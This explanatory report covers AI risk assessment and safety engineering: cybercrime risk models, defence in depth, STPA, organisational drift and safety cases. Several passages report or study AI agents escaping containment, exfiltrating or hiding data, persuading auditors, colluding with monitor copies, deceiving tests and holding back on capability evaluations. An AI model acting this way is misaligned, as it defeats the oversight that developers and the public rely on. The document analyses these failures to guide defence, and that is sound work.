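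The weak point is the link between the measurements and the harm. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know in enough detail how AI would cause real-world harm, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given safeguard threshold keeps the risk within the tolerance. A developer could still adopt the pairs of thresholds now. It would then have to decide in advance which safeguards each new level of ability requires, but it would set the numbers mostly by judgement.

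### Estimating in broad bands

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for assessing risk without exact probabilities. Assessors first search systematically for scenarios, so that they do not consider only widely discussed dangers. They work through the system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They consider harm from what the system does well and from its mistakes. A system might, for example, be very good at planning but bad at noticing that its plan is dangerous.

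The assessors then break each scenario into steps. In a simple case, they multiply the chance that an ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse causes harm. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, the assessors can use that figure to help estimate the chance of one step, but they have to consider how closely the test resembled real use. They then place the scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, which run from more than one in ten down to less than one in a trillion, and in one of six severity bands.

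When a team does the assessment, its members first make their estimates separately. If the estimates differ widely, the members compare their reasoning and can revise them. The team then keeps the highest estimate that is still well justified, and the final report card shows the worst scenario in each category.

Keeping the highest estimate makes it harder to overlook a serious danger, but it also biases the results upward, which makes them a poor basis for weighing costs against benefits. Showing only the worst scenario can understate the total risk, because the risks from separate scenarios add up. Ten separate scenarios with a one-in-1,000 chance each would get the same top score as one such scenario, although together they are about ten times as likely to cause harm. Assessors can check for this with a second table that counts the scenarios at each level.

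The method comes as a spreadsheet, which was still in its first user tests when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. They accept that nobody can properly validate an estimate for a kind of event that has never happened.

### Nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage in dollars from nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The chance of success is itself calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each of up to 14 steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers.

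The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies. No test directly measures how AI would change each factor, so they used scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For example, they asked experts how likely attackers would be to complete a certain step with an AI model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.

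The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, in which criminals lock and steal a small company's data and demand a ransom. Each expert made 50 estimates, giving for each a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and estimated again. This kind of repeated, structured consultation is called a Delphi study. It cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for one scenario, so for the other eight the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

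In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, where AI can research victims and write personal emails to them.

The expected damage fell for ransom attacks on large companies and for state espionage. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than for a world without AI, and these ranges left out the very high values that raise an average. Part of the fall came from how they expressed uncertainty, so the fall is weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

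The researchers also estimated the damage if AI could solve every task in the two tests, and these estimates were significantly higher still. Models have improved so much since October 2025 that this second set of estimates is probably the better guide to AI at the end of 2026.

Human and simulated experts both assessed the scenario with the small company. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The increase in damage that the human experts expected could therefore be more than ten times what the simulated experts expected. No record of real attacks yet shows which group was closer.

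The quality of the human experts' estimates also varied. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has reason to be less sure of it. Some of the nine gave wider ranges in such cases, but others barely widened theirs. One expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked the earlier number.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but comparisons within a risk model may be more reliable. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, attackers without AI fail more often at gaining extra access rights on one computer than at moving to other computers. With the AI of late 2025, they fail more often at moving to other computers. A company could use this comparison to decide which defences to check first, even if the estimate of total damage is badly wrong.

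### How far can anyone trust the numbers?

AI disasters have no track record, so their risk has to be estimated from other evidence. Reactor engineers in 1975 had no record of large meltdowns either, but they did have records of how often pumps and valves failed. Cybersecurity analysts have decades of incident reports, though these are incomplete because criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that safety evaluators have no comparable database of biological attacks, so experts have to reason about attacks that never happened. Loss of control is harder still to assess, because assessors would have to guess the steps leading to it as well as their odds. Calculated risks are therefore most trustworthy for ransom attacks, less so for engineered pandemics, and least so for loss of control.

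Experts may also be bad at estimating such risks. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. They surely overlap, so the chance implied by these estimates is lower, but the estimates are still remarkably high.

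The definition of a catastrophe may be part of the explanation. The organisers first planned to include any financial loss above $10 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot, because some estimates already put existing damage above $10 billion. The word "catastrophe" therefore covers both a $100 billion loss and mass death, which are very different risks even if each has a 10% chance of happening.

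Researchers can improve on a simple survey. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists several established methods, including one that gives more weight to experts who perform better, usually as measured by questions with known answers. This method works less well for catastrophes, because someone who is good at predicting next year's ransom payments may be no better than anyone else at predicting a pandemic.

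A commenter on SaferAI's post doubts that the multiplication helps, and thinks researchers would get better estimates by describing a particular AI model to experts and asking how much damage to expect, since the experts could then use everything they know about it. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes such direct estimates for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI ability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would reduce the risk most.

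Direct answers are quicker to collect but harder to check, because two experts can give the same total for opposite reasons. Researchers could ask for both kinds of estimate. A wide gap between them is a good reason to look for a mistake in one.

Adversaries make the risk from an AI system harder to calculate because, unlike a failing pump in a reactor, they adapt to safeguards. An attacker who meets a strong safeguard will try another route or another company's model. For loss of control, the AI system itself might be the adversary. The steps leading to harm also affect each other. If AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, crime becomes more profitable, and if the number of attempts then doubles too, the damage is four times as high.

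Murray and colleagues let experts estimate how the number of attackers would change, but they assume that defenders do not improve their defences and that safeguards do not limit attackers' use of the AI model. Both assumptions raise the estimates. Analysts can add improved defences and safeguards to a risk model and update it as attackers change their methods, but they then have more uncertain numbers to estimate.

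The remaining worry is false precision, because people may take a figure such as "0.01 attacks per year" more seriously than it deserves. A company can also steer the result. If it halves each of the five inputs in the small tree, the expected deaths fall by a factor of 32, although each change might look reasonable by itself. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what that is, so companies have a lot of freedom to choose a method.

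A company that calls a risk "low" without giving numbers has the same freedom, because it has still made an estimate, but outsiders cannot see which step they disagree with. Publishing the inputs with their ranges is therefore better, provided the company does not then quote only the middle result.

### When the analysis itself is wrong

Even wide ranges do not allow for the chance that the whole analysis is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, discusses this problem using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as its main example. Physicists had calculated that the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth was tiny. The paper points out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound.

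Suppose an analysis puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and in that case the true risk is one in 1,000. The overall risk is then:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 11/1,000,000

The overall risk is 11 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed. A more precise calculation would barely change it. If the same analysis had put the risk at one in a billion, the overall risk would still be about ten in a million.

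Careful work sometimes contains serious flaws. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one of the materials.

A second analysis can help if it is independent of the first. If each analysis has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the overall risk in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. If both depend on the same mistaken assumption, the second adds almost nothing.

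The argument's weakness is that it requires an estimate of the risk if the analysis is flawed, and the one in 1,000 above is only an assumption. A flaw could also mean the true risk is lower than calculated. The allowance for flaws therefore matters most when the calculated risk is tiny, because the true risk could then be much higher but only slightly lower. When the calculated risk is already one in 100, as in the middle column of the small tree, uncertainty about the inputs is usually the bigger problem.

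The argument is especially relevant to a developer that reports a very small risk of catastrophe. Suppose it calculates a risk of one in 10 million. The methods are so new that 10% seems a low estimate of the chance that the calculation has a serious flaw. If the risk given such a flaw is one in 1,000, the developer should treat the overall risk as about one in 10,000, which is 1,000 times what it calculated.

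## How do engineers guard against failures they did not foresee?

A risk calculation covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Engineers therefore also use protections that don't depend on predicting exactly what will go wrong, such as spare strength or several safeguards between a hazard and the people it could hurt. These methods work badly when one problem defeats several safeguards at once, and that problem is often in the organisation running the system.

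### Safety margins and fail-safe design

A safety margin is the gap between the greatest load an engineer expects and the load a system can bear. Suppose an engineer expects a footbridge to carry at most 10 tonnes and builds it to hold 30. The bridge will probably survive some rust, a bad batch of steel or an unusually large crowd, and the engineer does not need to know which of these will happen. Margins add cost and weight, so aircraft builders use smaller ones and inspect more often. US rules generally require an airliner's structure to bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service.

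AI developers can create a safety margin by setting a capability threshold below the level they consider dangerous. For example, a developer worried about models that can do three weeks of hacking work unaided could require strong safeguards at one week. But the margin may not last long, because models improve quickly. A larger problem is that nobody knows where the danger begins. Engineers can find a beam's limit by loading a sample until it breaks, but developers can't safely find the dangerous level of capability by making models more capable until one causes a disaster.

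A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when part of it breaks. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, whatever caused the burst. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a similar arrangement for stopping AI models during research. Staff can use a central system to halt a model's output, and the output also stops if the central system goes down.

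Fail-safe design needs a safe state to fall back on, such as a train stopped on its track. An airliner in flight has no equivalent because it cannot stop. Halting a research model usually loses only some work, but suddenly halting a model that helps run a hospital could hurt patients. Developers therefore lose some of this protection as people come to depend on their models, and they lose all of it once they publish a model's weights.

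### Defence in depth and shared weaknesses

Defence in depth means using several safeguards, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes it as stacking measures "to create safety through redundancy". A safeguard can stop an accident even when nobody foresaw how the one before it would fail, provided the same cause does not defeat both.

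Suppose a developer has three layers that each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 of the time, or one time in 1,000. Now suppose a shared weakness defeats all three 2% of the time, and that they fail independently the other 98% of the time. The chance that all three fail is then:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

This is about 21 times as high as before. Nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness, so improving the layers in other ways barely helps. In the table, each added layer also fails one time in ten.

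| Change | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| None | 2.1% |
| Make each layer ten times as reliable, but leave the shared weakness | 2.0% |
| Add a fourth layer with the same weakness | 2.0% |
| Halve the shared weakness | 1.1% |
| Add a fourth layer without the weakness | 0.2% |

A safeguard that fails one time in ten is poor by itself, but here it does more good than making the other three ten times better.

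Shared weaknesses are easy to miss because each safety layer can look sound when engineers test it alone. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and in 2011 one tsunami disabled 12 of them. Engineers try to prevent backups from failing together by placing them in separate locations and using different designs.

Different designs can still fail together. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 people separately wrote programs to the same specification. Over a million test cases, the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. AI safeguards could have the same weakness, since many of them are models trained on similar data with similar methods.

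*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this problem for alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. It compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, to see how much the failures overlap. If every technique failed under the same conditions, using all seven would be no safer than using one.

A developer can also test whether two layers of defense miss the same attacks. Suppose testers try the same 1,000 attacks on each layer, and each layer misses 100. If the layers failed independently, about ten attacks would get past both. If 60 get past both, the layers share a weakness. The test finds only the shared weaknesses that the testers' attacks happen to expose.

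### Must complex systems fail?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways the operators cannot see or predict. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly leads to another and leaves little time to step in. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to correct a mistake in exam results. Perrow thought extra safeguards could make accidents more likely, because they add parts that can interact, and he wanted to abandon nuclear power.

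Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that officers on a carrier normally give the orders, but in busy periods whoever knows most makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Crews train constantly, and commanders reward people who report their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's aircraft to land elsewhere while they searched, and the commander praised the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

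Both sides are hard to prove right. A follower of Perrow can attribute any long run without accidents to luck. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that the habits they observed caused those records. A navy also has public funding and no competitor trying to launch aircraft more cheaply.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. The United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, which seemed to support the Berkeley researchers, but Sagan found many near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed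 aircraft, believing that war had begun. The alarm system was meant as a safeguard, but it created a danger of its own. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

Frontier AI is complex. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* cites "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" as a reason why developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Frontier AI can also be tightly coupled, because an AI agent may take thousands of actions before anyone reads one. Developers have more control over coupling than over complexity. They can release a model in stages or make an agent wait for approval before a risky action, although both sacrifice some of the speed that makes agents useful.

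The habits of a carrier crew are harder to copy, because sailors repeat the same kind of landing thousands of times, while AI developers replace their most important component every few months. But developers could immediately start rewarding people who report mistakes, since that does not depend on a stable technology.

### Leveson's view: accidents as failures of control

Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen even when nothing breaks. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, and investigators concluded that the software had probably mistaken the jolt of the legs unfolding for a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software both did what their designers had specified, so more reliable parts would not have saved the spacecraft.

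Leveson would say that the designers failed to enforce the rule that the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground. On this view, safety is a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a computer program, gives commands based on its model of the situation and uses feedback to correct that model. Accidents happen when the model is wrong, the feedback does not arrive or the controller lacks the power to act. Managers and regulators are controllers too, so an investigation should cover them as well as the pilot or the faulty valve.

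Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems before an accident. It has four steps, which the town with the swimming pool could follow:

1. Identify the losses and hazards. The loss might be a death at the pool. STPA uses "hazard" for a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under bad conditions, such as people being in the water during a thunderstorm.
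2. Draw the control structure. The manager instructs the lifeguards, the lifeguards instruct the swimmers, and information flows back the other way.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The manager might not order people out of the water, might order them out in a way that causes a crush, might give the order too late, or might reopen the pool too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. The manager might not have heard the lifeguard's warning, or might have been worrying about refunds.

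STPA is useful against unforeseen failures because of its third step. The town can prepare for a late order without knowing what would delay it, for instance by letting any lifeguard close the pool. Engineers using STPA start from the commands that keep people safe and work out how each could go wrong, rather than starting from a particular mishap as they would with an event tree.

### Applying STPA to an AI agent

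In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an imaginary AI company that uses an AI agent for research without knowing whether it can trust the agent. The agent can browse the web and work with secret code. Other AI models and a human auditor check its work, and a security team can shut it down. Mylius took this set-up from a published sketch of how a company might argue that such an arrangement was safe.

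The analysis listed six kinds of loss to the company, including lost productivity and damage to its reputation, but concentrated on the theft of its secrets. It started from a list of 18 hazards and printed four: the agent could send secret data to outsiders, set up unauthorised channels of communication, hide data in work that looked harmless, or plant weaknesses in the company's systems for later use. Mylius assumed that an earlier study of threats had produced this list, and used STPA to identify how the company's own controls could allow the hazards to occur.

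The security team, for example, could fail to order a shutdown of the agent while data was leaking, order one when nothing had leaked, order one too late, or keep the agent off for too long. Mylius then worked out why a shutdown might come too late. The team might notice an attempted theft but hesitate because the company was racing to finish a project. It might also wrongly believe that closer monitoring was enough, or lack the authority to overrule the heads of research.

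In another scenario, the agent persuades the human auditor to approve suspicious work. In two more, the agent keeps information from earlier tasks that the company thought it had erased. Testing the model alone would probably miss several of these problems, because they also depend on how the company works.

The study does not show that STPA finds more problems than other methods, because Mylius compared the results with a sketch that was never meant to be complete. Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same problems. An analyst can also leave an important controller off the diagram, and STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a company still has to judge which scenarios matter most.

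These limits are a reason to combine STPA with other methods, and trying it need not take much staff time. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing software services. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius suggests that AI companies begin with one or two people and a single threat. When he wrote, the companies' published safety policies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic way of finding hazards.

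### How organisations drift

The security team that hesitates in Mylius's scenario has a well-known precedent in the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Each joint had two rings so that one could hold if the other failed. But the morning was unusually cold, which made the rubber in both rings stiff and slow to fill a gap.

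Gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, studied the problem and came to treat some damage as normal as shuttles kept returning safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision to launch, called this the "normalisation of deviance". Nobody had to break a rule knowingly, because each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

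The way NASA described safety margins also contributed to the Challenger accident. On an earlier shuttle flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and NASA called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the gas should not have eroded the ring at all. The damage was evidence that NASA did not understand the joint, so nobody could predict how deep the erosion would go next time.

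The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had launched. NASA managers challenged them, and the engineers felt they had to prove that the launch was unsafe. Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. Feynman found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while many engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

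An AI developer could drift in a similar way. Suppose a model gets around a restriction during a test and does no harm. If the staff patch the gap and carry on, the next such event will seem less alarming, and after ten such events may seem routine. A developer can resist this drift by deciding in advance what counts as a failure and requiring someone outside the project to approve any change to that standard.

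### Do AI developers have the safety culture they need?

Perrow doubted that good management could prevent every disaster, but the Berkeley researchers and Leveson both rely on it. People must be able to report problems without fear, and whoever is responsible for safety must be able to stop the work. Engineers call such shared habits and attitudes a safety culture.

Some evidence from OpenAI is encouraging. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), any employee can flag an incident for possible publication, and an internal Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. The company also paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after its monitors detected a breach. The pause is a better sign than a written policy because stopping was expensive.

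Other evidence is more worrying. In October 2026, OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three accused the company of putting its own interests first and feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident.

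Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A developer has to keep some information secret, since details of a security weakness could help an attacker. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Clear written rules about what they may share would help.

American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which does not regulate them, rather than to their employer. They can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. A similar programme for AI would let staff report a near miss without having to trust their managers. It would need strong security, because the reports would be valuable to attackers and competitors.

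### Where could OpenAI's layers fail together?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the safeguards the company uses from training to release. OpenAI tightened them after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. The safeguards have four layers. Alignment training should make the model behave as intended, isolation limits what it can reach, filters block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring alerts people who can step in. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

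OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, for ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

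This is sensible, because nobody can rely on a model's alignment while it is still in training, and a completely isolated model would be of little use to customers. It also means a model never has all four layers at full strength. The change to internal use deserves particular care, because employees give the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code before the company has seen how it behaves in everyday work.

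The layers differ enough to give some protection. In September, a research model got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. A kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), but monitoring still detected the breach. But several problems could weaken more than one layer at once.

A model that learned to deceive people by hiding its intentions could look well aligned in tests and also be harder to monitor. Monitoring is easier when a model writes its intentions into its reasoning, as some models do even when they plan to cheat. OpenAI checks how easy its models are to monitor during training and before release. This addresses the problem directly, but a model that can recognise a test might behave differently in it.

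Using AI to check AI could be another shared weakness. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to break through its barriers, and it uses AI agents along with people to investigate misuse. Models can try far more attacks than human testers. But if the models that test the barriers, watch for trouble and do the work all come from the same company, they may overlook the same things, much as the 27 programs failed on the same cases. Mylius's imaginary company faced a more serious form of this problem, because one of its monitors was a second copy of the agent it did not trust, and the two might have worked together.

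A sudden jump in a model's ability could also defeat several layers of protection. Developers build isolation, filters and monitoring for existing models, so a much more capable model might find gaps in all of them. A safety margin would help if developers strengthened every layer before a more capable model required it.

The same executives also manage all the layers. If a competitor is about to release a better model, they may feel pressure to shorten the tests, accept more false negatives from the filters and approve the safety review. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions, and outside organisations test the most capable models. These testers are especially valuable because they do not share the company's deadlines, although they depend on the company for access.

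OpenAI could look for such overlaps by testing the layers together. In a controlled exercise, it could assume that one layer had failed and see whether the others caught the problem. The exercise could include a manager who is reluctant to stop the work. OpenAI arranges its safeguards by stage of development, but it could also look for gaps by type of activity and by threat, as IAPS's *Adapting Cybersecurity Frameworks to Manage Frontier AI Risks* recommends.

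Adding a different kind of safeguard might help more than strengthening the existing ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists limiting a model's abilities as one kind of safeguard. A developer might, for example, leave dangerous biological information out of the training data. Someone who tricked such a model into ignoring its alignment training and got past the filters would still get poor help with a weapon. However, the model would also be less useful to legitimate biologists, and it might still work out some of the missing knowledge or find it online.

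## Who must show that an AI system is safe, and how?

Someone has to decide whether an AI system is safe enough to use, however many safeguards its developer adds. The evidence about frontier AI is often inconclusive, so the decision can depend on who has to prove what.

### Two defaults

Under American law, a company can't sell a new medicine until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and works. It can usually sell a dietary supplement without such proof, and the FDA has to show that the supplement is unsafe before banning it. Ephedra, a herbal supplement that people took to lose weight, stayed on sale until 2004, by which time reports had linked it to more than 100 deaths.

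Suppose tests on 100 AI models show that 10 are dangerous and 30 are safe, but are inconclusive for the other 60. If developers may release a model unless it has been shown to be dangerous, they can release 90. If they may release a model only after showing that it is safe, as the strong precautionary principle requires, they can release 30. If one of the 60 uncertain models is dangerous, the permissive rule allows its release, while the strict rule blocks the release of 59 safe models.

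The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. A developer that may proceed until someone proves its system dangerous has little reason to look hard for dangers, and outsiders who want to look usually lack access. If the developer must first show that the system is safe, it has a reason to pay for tests, but also to present the results favourably.

A strict rule can still be lenient if it demands little proof. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of keeping the chance of catastrophe below 0.1% for a set period of use. If that period is six months, the risk from one developer could reach about 0.2% a year. For a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people, that would be 200 times the looser limit derived from the Canvey Island figure. Clymer and colleagues do want stricter limits for worse disasters.

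### How a safety case works

Many British industries put the burden of proof on the operator by requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry.

A safety case has a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. The town with the swimming pool might claim that a child who falls in unseen is unlikely to drown. Its evidence might be that lifeguards reached a sinking dummy within 20 seconds in 48 of 50 drills. The argument would be that a child can survive 20 seconds under water, and that the drills took place at busy times without warning. A critic could accept the evidence but attack the argument, for instance by pointing out that the staff always dropped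 the dummy in the same corner.

Safety cases spread after the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. On 6 July 1988, workers there started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Government inspectors had visited the month before, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found their inspections too superficial to test the platform's safety.

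Cullen's 1990 report recommended requiring operators to show the regulator that they had identified and controlled the major hazards. Regulations followed in 1992, and an operator now can't run a platform in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts its safety case. Cullen also wanted HSE to take over safety regulation from the Department of Energy, which had been responsible for oil production as well.

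A safety case can also become a formality that fails to identify real dangers. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case that should have identified this danger but did not. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

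Haddon-Cave found that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly. An outside reviewer therefore provides no protection if it also assumes that the system is safe.

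Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision. Leveson warned in 2011 that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers also read an opposing "risk case". Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that bodies such as the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a fair point about the history, but it doesn't remove the bias Leveson described, so someone who gains from finding faults should still be allowed to argue against release.

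### Four ways to argue that AI is safe

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four types.

An inability argument is the claim that the system could not cause the disaster even if someone removed every restriction on it. A chess program, for example, cannot help anyone build a weapon. This is the simplest argument because it does not depend on safeguards, but it stops working once models become capable enough.

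In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. The developer assumes that the model or some of its users will try the best strategy they have for causing harm. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, then looks for such strategies and tries to carry them out. The strength of the argument depends on how good the red team is, and the argument can fail if several safeguards share a weakness.

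In a trustworthiness argument, a developer claims that its model could cause a disaster but reliably behaves as intended. The developer has to show that the model is reliable even in situations it never tested. Suppose one request in ten million makes a model behave dangerously. Testers who try 100,000 requests have only a 1% chance of finding the problem, but users who send a billion requests a day will trigger it about 100 times daily. The developer also has to show that the model will still behave well when it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expect this to require fundamental research advances.

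In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers' judgment that the system is safe, much as a regulator relies on human experts. This may become necessary if AI systems grow too complex for people to assess. But someone first has to make a trustworthiness argument, showing that the advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human decision-makers. If that argument is wrong, any safety claim the developer bases on the advisers' judgment is unsupported.

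Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as AI becomes more powerful. They rated 16 example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three, but monitoring and reading the model's written reasoning were among the best.

### An inability case, link by link

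A developer might want to show that a small model could not help an unskilled criminal shut down a hospital's computer network. Few people would believe this claim about the strongest models, because OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The table follows Clymer and colleagues' standard structure for an inability argument.

| Link in the argument | How it could fail |
|---|---|
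| The red team has found the ways a criminal could use the model | It studied software flaws but forgot that the model could help trick a hospital employee into giving away a password |
| A model that fails the test tasks could not help with a real attack | The tasks show what the model can do alone, but the criminal may need help with only one step |
| The model fails the tasks, even after training on worked examples | The red team stopped too soon |
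| This training brings out the model's full ability | The examples were poor, or the model held back |
| The model will not become more capable while it is in use | Someone connects it to better tools or trains it further |
| The red team is nearly as good as criminals at finding methods | The red team had a month, while criminals can keep trying and share what works |

The third link shows how much testing is needed to support a claim that a model can't do something. A model that succeeds in 2% of its attempts has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row, but a criminal can let it try thousands of times.

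The argument holds only if all six links hold. If each link has a 95% chance of holding and they are independent, the argument has a 74% chance. If each has a 99% chance, it has a 94% chance. If any link fails, the developer has not shown that the model is safe, though the model may still be safe.

The developer can strengthen several links in its safety case at once by adding a safety margin, using test tasks that are much easier than a real attack. It should also give the case an expiry date, because nobody can foresee what tools will exist in two years.

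In a February 2026 Risk Report, one of a series assessing the dangers of its models, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that the survey's sample was too small, that the answer options were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also pointed out that AI could add to the danger by greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

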